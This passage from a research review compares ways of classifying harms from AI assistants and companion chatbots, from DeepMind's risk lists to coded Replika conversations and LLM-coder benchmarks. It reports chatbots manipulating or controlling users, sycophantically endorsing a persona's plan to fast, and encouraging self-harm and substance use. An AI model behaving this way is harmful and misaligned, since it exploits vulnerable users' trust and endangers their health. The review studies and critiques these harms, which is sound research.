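Their chapter on relationships covers emotional dependence, which is not among the 21 risks. It starts from values that characterize good relationships between people (benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care) and identifies four risks: direct emotional or physical harm to users, fewer opportunities for personal development, exploitation of emotional dependence, and material dependence on the assistant.

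Gabriel and colleagues also classify an assistant's ethical failures by who benefits and who is harmed. They think a good assistant must respect the claims of everyone involved, and they consider four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. In six of the eight failures they list, one party gains disproportionately at the expense of the user or society. An assistant could manipulate its user to serve the developer's goals, help its user dominate other people, or restrict its user's freedom too much for the sake of national security. In the other two, the user or society suffers and nobody benefits, as when an assistant breaks.

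The word "disproportionately" matters because an assistant is supposed to favor its user to some extent. Gabriel and colleagues say that people can often recognize a disproportionate advantage by intuition, but that the standard must ultimately come from principles with public support, including civil and human rights.

This scheme is useful for assigning responsibility but hard to apply to a transcript. If the fifteen-year-old's chatbot tries to keep him online because its developer rewarded long sessions, the developer gains at his expense. If the chatbot acquired that goal without the developer wanting it, the assistant gains. The message would be the same in both cases, so a person labeling the transcript couldn't tell which category it belongs in.

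Some issues appear only when many people use assistants. For example, if every assistant in a city reserved tables at three restaurants so that its user could decide later, each user would benefit from the extra choice, but the restaurants would appear fully booked while half empty. Gabriel and colleagues call for research into how assistants can cooperate to avoid such collective action problems. They also worry that people without assistants will fall behind those who have them, and that assistants will entrench political views by telling users what they expect to hear. A coder who labels conversations one at a time cannot detect any of these problems. In the restaurant example, each conversation would look like good service.

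### The AI Model Risk Catalog

Rao and colleagues used the 2023 list to classify the risks described in model cards, which developers publish alongside AI models on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. In July 2024 the site had about 461,000 cards. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. The researchers identified 2,863 distinct risks in the 2,672 cards with unique text.

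GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, did most of the extraction and coding. It classified each risk three times, and the researchers kept categories that came up at least twice. On a sample of 50 risks, its categories matched a manual coding 84% of the time, not corrected for chance agreement. The researchers then reviewed the whole catalog and found fewer than 1% of the classifications wrong. The 84% figure is probably the better guide to accuracy, since people checking an existing label may let a doubtful one pass.

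Over 62% of the developers' risks were classified under representation and toxicity, partly because the DeepMind list has no category for ordinary technical failures. Risks that fitted no category were also put there. Rao and colleagues therefore preferred the version in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of published AI risks, which adds a category for system safety, failures and limitations. With this version, 37% of the risks fell into the new category and 44% into discrimination and toxicity, so the first coding had overstated how much developers write about bias.

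The researchers compared these risks with the 967 in the MIT repository and with 869 incidents recorded by January 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports about AI failures.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
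| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical failures, which together make up about half of the incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation. The figures on malicious use support this conclusion much better for developers than for researchers.

The incident column does not show how often each harm happens. News outlets are more likely to report a scam that uses a fake video than a person who gradually stops making decisions without a chatbot. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the database may reflect biases in media coverage and that slow, systemic harms are less likely to appear in it. They therefore see researchers' attention to overreliance as forward-looking rather than misplaced.

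### Anticipated risks that have since appeared

Weidinger and colleagues listed fraud as an anticipated risk in both 2021 and 2022. In Rao and colleagues' data, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of incidents. In one, scammers used deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. But the database covers all kinds of AI, including a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray, and deepfake videos can be made without a language model. The figure shows that people commit fraud with AI, whereas Weidinger and colleagues made the more specific claim that people could use language models for it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which builds on their list, is more suitable because it counts only incidents involving generative AI. It also records who suffered each harm and what led to it.

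Studies of language models themselves now provide evidence on the disclosure of private information. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found a higher rate of disclosure to a human-like ChatGPT, and participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* described feeling free from judgment. Both findings match what Weidinger and colleagues predicted. But the risk they anticipated was that someone would exploit this trust, and showing that would require tracing what a company or a thief did with the information.

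### Whose foresight?

The 21 risks began as the concerns of people who worked for a company that builds language models, so the list may reflect their position. They may notice problems that their own tests can measure and miss problems that users experience. Their employer also has an interest in how the public understands the risks, so the decision to leave out the working conditions of data labelers could look self-serving, although the 2023 list includes unfair pay for such work.

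The researchers concede much of this. The 2021 report states that outsiders may not be able to recognize a local stereotype, and that the people it hurts often have the expertise. Gabriel and colleagues write that a work by subject matter experts is likely to have "certain blind spots", and they recommend studies that involve the people affected. They defend expert lists by arguing that it may be too late to change a technology by the time everyone can see its consequences. Researchers also could not have surveyed users of advanced assistants before those assistants existed. The 2022 paper places much of the responsibility for reducing the risks on the organizations that develop the models, so it is not obviously self-serving.

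This is a good reason to let experts write the first list, but it does not show that they chose the right categories. The 2022 paper treats the belief that a chatbot has a coherent identity over time as a user's mistake that may lead to overreliance. Someone who posts "She's been a stranger since the update" is complaining that the identity did not last. A researcher classifying this post under the paper's 21 risks could record that the user had anthropomorphized the chatbot, but would have no category for the loss.

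## Lists drawn from the scholarly literature on ChatGPT, therapy chatbots and human-likeness

The DeepMind researchers largely chose the risks on their list themselves. Other researchers have tried to make that choice less personal by starting from published scholarship. Some merge older checklists, while others collect papers on a subject and group the concerns in them, as *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (2024) did for generative AI as a whole. Three narrower reviews cover ChatGPT, therapy chatbots, and chatbots that seem human.

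### Ninety-three issues for ChatGPT

When ChatGPT appeared, much of the ethical debate was about students cheating and whether a chatbot can be a paper's author. In *The ethics of ChatGPT*, Stahl and Eke (2023) wanted a broader and more systematic account, and started from three methods for anticipating the ethical problems of new technologies, each with its own checklist. Anticipatory technology ethics takes its issues from philosophy and groups them under harms, rights, justice and wellbeing. Ethical impact assessment uses the four principles of biomedical ethics (autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice) and adds privacy. ETICA, which Stahl helped develop, derives its categories from an analysis of ten emerging technologies.

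All three methods date from the early 2010s, so Stahl and Eke added a list of AI issues that a group of academics had compiled for the European Parliament in 2020. The combined list has 93 entries, which they describe as partly overlapping. Autonomy appears three times, and nine entries have "privacy" in their names. Someone classifying the post about a divorce and ads for lawyers could choose "information privacy", "relational privacy", "use limitation" or several others. Stahl and Eke used the list to prompt reflection, and it works for that purpose, but two coders would rarely agree on an entry.

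For each issue, Stahl and Eke wrote a short account of how ChatGPT might make things better or worse. They then scored the likelihood and severity of each effect from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two numbers, giving every issue a benefit score and a harm score of up to 9. They sorted the thirty issues with the maximum harm score into four groups: social justice and rights (such as digital divides and exclusion), individual needs (such as safety, autonomy and informed consent), culture and identity, and environmental impacts.

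Most lists of ethical issues leave out benefits. In Stahl and Eke's list, eleven issues received the maximum benefit score, including health, animal welfare, the financial system and people's ability to think their own thoughts. Stahl and Eke explain that such large matters depend on communication between many groups, and that ChatGPT could help by translating between their vocabularies. This reason is so general that it would support a high score for almost any issue. Sustainability, the labor market and the good life are among both the top benefits and the top harms, so when Stahl and Eke subtract harms from benefits, ChatGPT appears to barely affect them.

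The scores summarize forecasts. On responsibility, for example, Stahl and Eke thought that generated text could help people understand complex situations, but that powerful organizations were much more likely to use it to confuse public debate and avoid blame. On digital divides, they expected the people and companies with the most money and education to gain the most, as with earlier technologies. Both forecasts are plausible, but multiplying two numbers adds no evidence for them. Stahl and Eke reviewed each other's work, did not report how often they agreed, and conceded that their analysis was "somewhat idiosyncratic".

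They tested the list by checking whether it covered concerns raised in other publications, and found a large overlap with DeepMind's 21 risks. This is a weak test because a list with an entry called "harms to society" will cover nearly any concern.

The version of ChatGPT they assessed is also out of date. In 2023 they described ChatGPT as a text-based system and only assumed that it would one day be able to speak. Their search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, for "ethics AND ChatGPT" returned 25 results. The 2023 scores do not apply to today's chatbots, though other researchers could repeat the assessment for them.

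### Ten themes in papers on therapy chatbots

Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues (2025) derived the categories in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* from the papers they read. In September 2024 they searched seven databases (PubMed, Embase, APA PsycINFO, Web of Science, Scopus, the Philosopher's Index and the ACM Digital Library) for work on the ethics of AI chatbots in the role of a therapist. The search produced 2,729 records, of which only 35 were suitable. Exploratory searches and the reference lists of papers already found supplied another 66, for a total of 101. Following references helps find missed work, but it favors papers that cite one another and may therefore share the same concerns.

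One researcher did most of the coding, and a second coded several papers for comparison. A concern became a theme if more than two papers raised it. The researchers recorded which papers mentioned a theme only briefly.

| Theme | Papers | Share of the 101 | Brief mention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and confidentiality | 62 | 61% | 25 |
| Safety and harm | 52 | 51% | 0 |
| Justice | 41 | 41% | 12 |
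| Effectiveness | 38 | 38% | 7 |
| Responsibility and accountability | 31 | 31% | 12 |
| Empathy and humanness | 29 | 29% | 1 |
| Explicability, transparency and trust | 26 | 26% | 10 |
| Anthropomorphism and deception | 24 | 24% | 5 |
| Health care workers' jobs | 16 | 16% | not given |
| Autonomy | 12 | 12% | 4 |

Privacy ranks first when all mentions are counted, but when brief mentions are excluded, safety leads with 52 papers and privacy falls to 37. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers counted every safety paper as a fuller discussion, reasoning that each one named a specific kind of harm.

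The most common safety concern, raised in 20 papers, was how a chatbot would respond to a suicidal user or another emergency. In one example, a user posing as a child told a mental health chatbot about being raped, and it replied that this showed how much the user cared about connection. Other papers warned that chatbots could give harmful advice, or that a chatbot therapist that is always available could make users dependent and isolated.

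Autonomy ranks last partly because of how the researchers defined the categories. They counted a concern under autonomy only if it did not already belong under privacy, deception or another theme, and they note in their discussion that autonomy is also part of several other themes. A broader autonomy category could have ranked near the top.

*Ethical implications of conversational agents in global public health* (Luxton, 2020), one of the 101 papers, is a short commentary on bias, harm, privacy and unequal access. It also describes benefits, such as round-the-clock availability in countries with as few as two mental health workers per 100,000 people. Its section on privacy is four sentences long and reports no breach, yet it appears to count as one of the 37 fuller discussions. Luxton warns that a chatbot could mishandle a suicidal user, which is a risk rather than a documented harm.

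### Does frequency show importance?

The table, with privacy at the top and autonomy at the bottom, ranks themes by how many papers discuss them. The importance of a harm depends instead on how many people suffer it, how often and how badly. The paper counts could reflect importance if most scholars had independently observed what happens to users, but only about one in ten of the 101 papers reported empirical research. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues found few papers that drew on patients' experiences. They also found that the lack of humanness came up mainly in empirical studies of people such as psychiatrists, and much less in other kinds of paper. A theme can therefore matter to the people involved and still get little attention in the ethics literature.

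Commentators may mention privacy so often because it is easy to discuss without data. Laws and professional codes already require confidentiality, so an author only has to point out that chatbot companies fall outside these rules. A researcher would have to follow users for months to show that chatbots make people lonelier.

How often an issue appears also depends on where a review starts. Only one of the 101 papers discussed the environmental impact of language models, whereas environmental impacts are one of Stahl and Eke's four groups of serious harms. Stahl and Eke began with checklists that had several environmental entries, while researchers who write about therapy rarely consider energy use.

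The ranking changes again in *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* (2025), which covers 27 papers. Bias and fairness come first with seven papers, while privacy and security have only three. The rankings may differ partly because this review seems to have counted each paper under a single issue, whereas the therapy review let one paper count toward several themes.

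Which concerns appear in the literature also depends on who is writing. According to *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (2026), only three of 20 studies of counseling chatbots based on language models mentioned potential harms, and only briefly. Nearly half of the 20 appeared in computer science venues. Someone who counted concerns in these studies alone would conclude there was little to worry about.

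*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the inference directly. Diel and colleagues collected 119 papers on how chatbots based on language models may damage mental health, and counted how many of the 32 purely conceptual papers discussed each harm. Data security came up most often, in 13 papers, followed by bias and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), with 12 each. Nine papers discussed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Diel and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear how much these often-named problems actually harm anyone's mental health.

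Empirical work has not yet filled the gap. Of 29 papers on chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested them with invented patient messages or similar benchmarks, and only two studied conversations between patients and chatbots. The benchmark tests show that a chatbot can produce a dangerous answer, but not how often real users receive one or whether they follow it.

A low count also doesn't show that a harm is minor. Only one of the 32 conceptual papers mentioned the risk that a sudden shutdown will leave dependent users without support. This is the entry closest to the complaint "She's been a stranger since the update", but a researcher who ranked harms by how many papers mention them would put it at the bottom.

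Observing chatbots in use produces different categories from reviewing the literature. *Ethical decision-making for large language model use* (2026) describes an 18-month study with mental health practitioners who examined 137 counseling sessions. In 110 of them, peer counselors used the chatbot for their own problems. The other 27 were simulations that clinical psychologists evaluated. The researchers identified 15 ethical violations in five groups. One group, "deceptive empathy", covers false emotional connection created by human-like replies. Another is poor therapeutic collaboration, in which users have little say in how the session goes. None of the ten themes from the literature has that name, although it might fit under autonomy. The study shows that violations occurred in sessions, which a count of commentaries cannot show, but the sessions all came from one online platform, and a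 violation does not prove that a patient was harmed.

Reviews of the literature are still useful for collecting arguments and finding neglected subjects. A concern that scholars from several disciplines raise independently also deserves investigation, but the number of papers that raise it does not establish whether it is justified.

### Twenty-two studies of human-likeness

"Deceptive empathy" belongs to a wider debate about whether companies should make chatbots seem human. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on this question in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising...*. In October 2025 they searched five databases and three preprint collections, and added one paper by hand. They kept only papers that dealt with chatbots of the language model era, made anthropomorphism a central subject and contained explicit ethical analysis. Of 910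 records, 22 papers remained, 17 of them from 2025.

This review is the only one of the three to report agreement corrected for chance. Two reviewers read the full texts and agreed on 92.5% of their decisions about which papers to include, with a kappa of 0.76. One researcher then extracted the ethical claims and another checked the work, so the kappa does not show that independent coders would find the same ethical issues in a paper.

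The 22 papers mostly agree on the usual definition of anthropomorphism. Seven draw on a 2007 theory by psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo. According to this theory, people anthropomorphize because knowledge about humans comes easily to mind, because they want to understand and predict what a thing will do, and because they want company. Twelve offer no theory.

Researchers disagree about what to look for in practice when they study anthropomorphism. Some focus on cues, which are features of the chatbot such as a name, a voice, emojis or the phrase "I feel". Others focus on what users believe. Ferrario and colleagues sort these beliefs into three kinds: that the chatbot knows and understands things, that it has feelings and cares, and that it can fill a social role such as friend or therapist. Many papers cover only one kind. A user may trust a chatbot's knowledge of tax law without thinking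 that it cares about them, so two studies that measure different beliefs can reach opposite results about anthropomorphism without contradicting each other.

Different beliefs about a chatbot also lead to different risks. People who take it for an expert may rely on bad advice. Those who think it cares may tell it too much or put off seeking professional help, and those who treat it as a partner may become dependent on it or withdraw from other people. The values at stake across the 22 papers are autonomy, dignity, justice, privacy and accountability. For a coder, separating users' beliefs from their consequences is more useful than a single category called "anthropomorphism".

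### Is human-likeness a harm or a benefit?

Critics often say a human-like chatbot deceives its users, but some of the 22 papers dispute the word "deceive". The philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani argues that deception may require an intention to mislead, which is not always present, and that the real problem is false belief. Users who wrongly think a chatbot understands them will apply the norms of human conversation to it, and their choices may no longer serve their own aims. Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay reserve the term "dishonest anthropomorphism" for designers who deliberately exploit the tendency to humanize. They accept illusions that users enter knowingly, for instance as entertainment.

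Knowing consent is a sensible test for a game or a short piece of fiction, but it is less convincing for a companion chatbot. As the French committee noted in 2021, people can become attached to one while fully aware that it is a machine. Jan-Willem van der Rijt and two other philosophers argue that people violate their own dignity when they treat a chatbot as a member of the moral community. If they are right, doing so is an ethical issue even when the user is well informed, contented and not harmed in the ordinary sense.

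Some scholars argue that human-like chatbots can support autonomy, wellbeing and inclusion, and can help people explore their identity or recover from trauma. A friendly conversation may also suit people who find formal interfaces intimidating. Ferrario and colleagues mention this case in their introduction, but none of the three works they cite for it is among the 22 they analyzed. Those 22 describe more modest benefits, namely greater trust, relief, openness to care and easier access to support. Ferrario and colleagues attribute the focus on risk to the field being young and lacking mature empirical work. Their selection rules may also have contributed, since they would exclude a study that found happier users but made no ethical argument. The rules also excluded commentaries, and Ferrario and colleagues say this may have left some risks underrepresented as well.

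Stefanie Klein's 2025 meta-analysis of experiments, which Ferrario and colleagues discuss as background, found that human-like cues have a small positive effect on users' social responses, including trust and rapport. But more trust is a benefit only if the chatbot deserves it, so a critic could cite the same result as evidence of danger. Inclusion can also be an argument against human-likeness, because a chatbot that imitates one style of "normal" conversation may disadvantage neurodivergent people.

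In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue against rules that remove warmth from all chatbots, because the same sympathetic sentence can console one user, make another dependent and strengthen a third's delusion. Such rules would take support away from isolated people, including students who said that a companion chatbot had eased their suicidal thoughts. They would also fail to address the cause of the harm, which usually builds up over many exchanges. If access is unlimited, a chatbot that coolly offers a list of options can do the same damage as one that says "I understand, and I am here." Xu and colleagues add that users who cannot get warmth from regulated products will look for it in unregulated ones, though they give no figures for this.

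They also object to protecting only listed groups, such as minors or people with a psychiatric diagnosis. No list is complete, and a person who was doing well in January may be vulnerable in March after a divorce. They propose looking instead for five kinds of vulnerable situation: physical, emotional, cognitive, relational, and those that put a person's autonomy at risk. A bereaved teenager in an isolated household might be in several at once.

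This is the most persuasive position in the debate, and it is close to the French committee's view that the limits on personification should depend on the application. The evidence Diel and colleagues reviewed gives it some support. In a study that followed 3,843 adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The user's earlier mental health seems to matter, although the study did not compare more and less human-like chatbots.

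Xu and colleagues make an exception for minors. They would keep age as a reason for extra caution because a chatbot may shape what a fifteen-year-old expects from relationships without leaving any sign in the conversation. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) likewise treats human-likeness as something designers can adjust to reduce risks to adolescents and support their autonomy.

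The proposal makes such cases hard to count. A coder can mark a single message as affectionate, but needs the rest of the conversation, and often some knowledge of the user's life outside it, to decide whether the affection is consoling the user or trapping them.

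## Coding conversations with companion chatbots

Conversations with companion chatbots are private, which makes it hard to test Xu and colleagues' argument that harm builds up over many exchanges. Researchers have obtained such conversations by collecting screenshots that users post online, by asking users to donate their chat histories, and by having software pose as a user. Their findings also depend on how much of a conversation they choose to judge at once.

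### Thirteen harmful behaviors

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 people posted on r/replika, a Reddit forum for Replika users, between March 2017 and March 2023. It was presented in 2025 at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference. The researchers extracted the text from screenshots with text-recognition software and identified each speaker by position, with Replika on the left and the user on the right. Each excerpt came with the user's post, which sometimes showed how the user felt about the exchange.

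The researchers started with categories from existing taxonomies of AI harms, such as emotional harm, loss of agency and financial loss. Two of them tried these on 400 excerpts and found that they fitted badly. The categories described outcomes, which a screenshot seldom shows, and left out problems such as manipulation, sexual harassment and infidelity. The team therefore rebuilt the list around what the chatbot does and borrowed categories from research on how people mistreat their partners and friends. This produced 12 categories, and the team added another during a second round of coding.

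| Category | Behavior | Share of harmful excerpts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harassment and violence (34.3%)** | Sexual misconduct | 16.3% | Grabs and kisses a user, who types "STOP" |
| | Antisocial behavior | 10.0% | Proposes robbing a bank for fun |
| | Physical aggression | 8.0% | Approves of hitting a brother with a belt |
| **Relational transgression (25.9%)** | Disregard | 13.2% | Changes the subject when a user mentions a bullied daughter |
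| | Control | 6.2% | Tells a user to leave work early to spend time with it |
| | Manipulation | 3.5% | Asks for a necklace when the user is short of coins |
| | Infidelity | 3.0% | Confesses to a crush on someone else |
| **Misinformation (18.7%)** | – | 18.7% | Calls the French Open a golf tournament |
| **Verbal abuse and hate (9.4%)** | Verbal abuse | 6.4% | "You're a failure" |
| | Biased opinion | 3.0% | Equates being gay with being perverted |
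| **Substance abuse and self-harm (7.4%)** | Substance abuse | 4.5% | Invites a user over for spaghetti and cannabis |
| | Self-harm and suicide | 2.9% | Tells a user who plans to die to do their best |
| **Privacy violations (4.1%)** | – | 4.1% | Claims to have hidden a camera in someone's house |

Relational transgression is the main addition to earlier lists. DeepMind's list of 21 risks includes manipulation but has no entry for a chatbot that is indifferent or unfaithful to its user. The thirteen behaviors describe what the chatbot writes, so they still don't cover the complaint "She's been a stranger since the update", in which the user is grieving over something the company changed.

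Control and manipulation are also hard to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues define control as open and manipulation as subtle. They classify emotional blackmail as manipulation but "I'll do anything to make you stay with me" as control. A coder could defend either label when the chatbot tells a fifteen-year-old it will be sad if he logs off.

The two coders reached a kappa above 0.67 in every category on a fresh sample of 400 excerpts, then split another 1,200. Of the 2,000 excerpts that people coded, 454 (22.7%) contained harmful behavior. GPT-4o coded the rest, using a definition and examples for each category. Its kappa with the human coders was 0.66 on the 2,000 excerpts they had coded.

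In the full dataset, 29.3% of excerpts were harmful. The researchers had drawn the first 2,000 at random, so GPT-4o probably labeled excerpts harmful more readily than the human coders did. They also checked 30 excerpts in each category that GPT-4o had labeled harmful, with a kappa of 0.75, but this check could not reveal harmful excerpts that GPT-4o had labeled harmless.

### Four roles in a harmful exchange

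Zhang and colleagues also classify the chatbot's role by who started the harmful behavior and whether the chatbot took part in it directly or only encouraged or allowed it.

| | Direct involvement | Indirect involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot starts it** | **Perpetrator:** insults a user without provocation | **Instigator:** brings beer and cocaine into a role-play, where the user then overdoses |
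| **User starts it** | **Facilitator:** tells a user who wants to drink heavily, "It would be my pleasure to help you" | **Enabler:** answers "LETS DO IT!!!" when a user talks of diving off a tall building |

The roles add information that the thirteen behaviors lack. Both the cocaine scene and the offer to help with drinking count as substance abuse, but Replika raised the subject only in the first. The distinction between facilitator and enabler is harder to apply. "LETS DO IT!!!" makes Replika an enabler because it endorses the user's idea, but it also reads as an offer to join in, which would make Replika a facilitator. Zhang and colleagues give no counts or agreement figures for the roles, so readers can't tell whether two coders would assign the same ones.

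The researchers hope the roles will help assign responsibility. They would hold developers accountable when the chatbot is a perpetrator, look to the developers' design choices when it is an instigator, and blame the organization for missing safeguards in the other two cases. Since the company behind the chatbot is responsible in all four cases, the roles seem more useful for choosing a remedy than for assigning responsibility. Audits of training data may reduce the harm a chatbot starts by itself, whereas a chatbot that goes along with a user's dangerous behavior needs a way to recognize the danger and stop.

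### Why the shares are not rates of harm

People post conversations that shocked, amused or upset them, and have less reason to post ordinary, comforting ones. In one popular challenge on r/replika, users gave their chatbot a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do, and some reported that it simulated a murder. Such posts raise the share of antisocial behavior in the data, even if the user was only curious.

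The 16.3% for sexual misconduct is thus a share of the harmful excerpts that users chose to publish. It amounts to about 4.7% of all the excerpts, and neither figure estimates the chance that a Replika user will receive an unwanted advance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who post may differ from other users. Their data end in March 2023, soon after Replika's maker had shut down erotic role-play amid complaints, so the findings describe an old version of one product.

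Zhang and colleagues also use "harmful" for both actual and potential harm. They call harm actual when a user reports it or expresses an emotion such as fear or anger, and potential when the behavior could have bad consequences. The shares count both equally, so an excerpt from a user who laughed at the claim about the French Open adds as much to the total as one from a user whom Replika frightened.

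### Language models as coders

Companies and researchers would like language models to code conversations because human coders cannot read millions of them. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,123 Replika conversations from Reddit. It adapted eight of Zhang and colleagues' thirteen behaviors, leaving out disregard, infidelity, misinformation, biased opinion and privacy violations, and added a "no harm" category.

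Accuracy ranged from 26% for a small Llama model to 86% for GPT-4o, the model Zhang and colleagues had used. Manipulation was the hardest category. None of the 20 models reached 80% precision on it, so more than a fifth of each model's manipulation labels were wrong. Substance abuse was much easier, presumably because those conversations contain telltale words such as "weed".

Many models also labeled harmless conversations as harmful. Mistral Medium 3 did so for 417 of the 465 harmless conversations. In one harmless role-play, a man drags the user's character away while Replika's character escapes, and some models classified this as physical aggression. A company that relied on such a model would interrupt many harmless role-plays.

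The accuracy figures are probably too high because the models' answers influenced the answer key used to grade them. One person labeled every conversation, and these labels agreed only moderately with the most common answer among the 20 models (kappa 0.59). The annotator then revised the labels while looking at the models' answers. No second person coded the conversations independently, so the study does not measure how well people agree on these categories.

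Six of the models also helped select the conversations from a pool of 43,851, and every conversation in the benchmark was classified as unsafe by at least four of them. The benchmark therefore excludes harmful conversations that most of the six missed, so it cannot measure how often models overlook them.

The selection also affects the category shares. About 48% of the conversations fall under sexual behavior, but this can't be compared directly with the earlier 16.3% as a measure of Replika's misconduct, because Ren and colleagues widened the category to include sexual conversations that the user enjoys. They give the same label to an adult's welcome flirtation and an advance that continues after "STOP", although only the advance clearly wrongs someone.

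### Harm from supportive replies

Screenshots posted by users tend to miss harms that the users do not notice or mind. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, avoided this problem by creating nine fictional users: one man and one woman for each of four conditions (depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and eating disorders), and a male "incel", a member of an online subculture in which men blame women for their own lack of a partner. Language models wrote the descriptions, and a clinical psychologist chose the most suitable ones.

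Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the personas. The researchers chose it partly because it rarely broke off a sensitive role-play with a safety warning. Another program scored each message for consistency with the persona and had low-scoring ones rewritten before Replika received them. After some introductory conversation, the personas led Replika through 25 risky scenarios, such as pledging to stop eating, drinking to get through the night, or sharing bank details. This produced 1,674 exchanges.

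GPT-5 coded 90.9% of Replika's replies as supportive or mirroring, meaning they affirmed or echoed what the persona had written. Only 1.4% rejected something or set a boundary. GPT-5 rated 15.2% of all replies as harmful, but when a persona had just announced a risky plan, it rated 71.8% of the supportive replies as harmful. One persona with an eating disorder felt guilty about a meal and wanted to eat nothing the next day. Replika praised her self-awareness and wrote, "I'll support you in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what."

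That sentence would be kind if the plan were to visit a doctor. A coder who saw only Replika's messages would have no reason to mark it, and a user determined to fast might welcome it and never post a complaint. This probably explains part of why the results differ from those of the Reddit study, in which harassment and violence formed the largest category.

Harmful replies were concentrated in certain scenarios. The rate was 62.5% when a persona with an eating disorder wanted to compensate for eating, and 56.2% when a persona with post-traumatic stress disorder used alcohol or drugs to cope. It was zero in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts and in all four written specifically for anxiety. Developers may have prepared Replika for open talk of suicide but not for a plan to skip meals, though the study did not test this explanation. On Character.AI, a service where users create chatbot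 characters, the same personas received harmful replies in 35.7% of 1,586 exchanges.

The high agreement between GPT-5 and human coders is only limited evidence that GPT-5's labels are reliable. On 100 exchanges, GPT-5 matched the human labels for 72% of the persona messages, which could have several labels, and for 84% of the reply types. On 250 exchanges, it matched 86.8% of the judgments about harm. Juneja and Lomidze did not correct these figures for chance agreement. GPT-5 labeled about 85% of all replies harmless and about 91% supportive. If the samples resembled the whole set, a coder who gave every reply those two labels would have matched GPT-5 almost as often as the human coders did on harm, and more often than they did on reply type.

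The finding that Replika rarely objects is probably reliable, since 90.9% is far too high for ordinary coding errors to explain. The harm rates are less certain, and because they come from scenarios that the researchers wrote to provoke failure, they do not measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

### Coding user and chatbot messages in pairs

If the same reply can help one user and endanger another, a coding scheme needs to label both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a scheme, the AI Companion Vulnerability-Response Taxonomy (AC-VRT). Coders put each user message into one of five categories: distress with an outside cause, distress without one, a request for help, a significant belief, or no vulnerability. They put each chatbot message into one of seven: pushback, boundary-setting or referral; caring;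 practical support; a follow-up question; emotional validation; agreement with a belief; or anything else.

Reading the paired labels together shows things that neither label shows alone. For example, a chatbot's agreement is harmless when a user says they like autumn, but it looks like sycophancy when the user has just said that all the history taught in schools is fabricated.

Chu and colleagues applied the scheme to about 47,000 messages. Users of Replika and Character.AI donated some of them, and the rest came from a study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Two of the researchers independently coded 300 exchanges, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.66. Gemini 3 Flash, which coded everything, had a kappa of 0.70 with one of them and 0.59 with the other. Also counting matches with a coder's second choice of label raised the three values to between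 0.70 and 0.81.

Gemini was weakest at identifying pushback, boundaries and referrals. It found only about a third of the replies that the researchers had put in this category, and often labeled the others as validation. Counts of how often chatbots resist their users are therefore too low.

The researchers used the labels to estimate how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message. Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the preferences that would best explain a system's choices. Overall, the estimates predicted new conversations about as well as simple frequencies did, so readers can treat the estimates roughly as frequencies.

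When users expressed distress without an outside cause, GPT-4.1 was more likely to offer practical support than Character.AI, by 25 percentage points, or Replika, by 30. Replika mostly asked questions. These differences may not come from the chatbots alone, because the GPT-4.1 users were taking part in an organized study while the others chose which of their own chats to donate.

The comparison over time is more informative because it follows one chatbot with the same group of people. Over the four weeks, the probability that GPT-4.1 would answer this kind of distress with a follow-up question fell by about eight percentage points a week. The probability that it would set a boundary, push back or refer the user elsewhere rose by about four points a week, though very few of these replies challenged what the user had written. The mix of user messages stayed stable, so it does not seem to explain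 the trend.

Chu and colleagues interpret the trend as a gradual withdrawal from users in distress. That is plausible, but a referral may be what a distressed person needs, and the study did not measure whether users were worse off in the fourth week than in the first.

### Separating reliance from harm

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to the user, whereas the schemes described so far concentrate on what the chatbot does. Its Taxonomy of Relational Risks has two parts, drawn from separate literature reviews. One lists 14 behaviors that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether one's feelings are justified. The other lists 35 harms to the user, to a relationship or to the user's wider social life.

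The researchers separated the parts so they could study whether reliance and harm occur together rather than assume it. They counted a bad experience as a harm only if the conversation linked it to the chatbot. One user told Replika about his wife's infidelity, and Replika asked for his name. He wrote that he felt unheard and was heartbroken. The researchers counted this distress as a harm, but not his grief over the infidelity. Zhang and colleagues would probably have coded the exchange as disregard, based on what Replika wrote.

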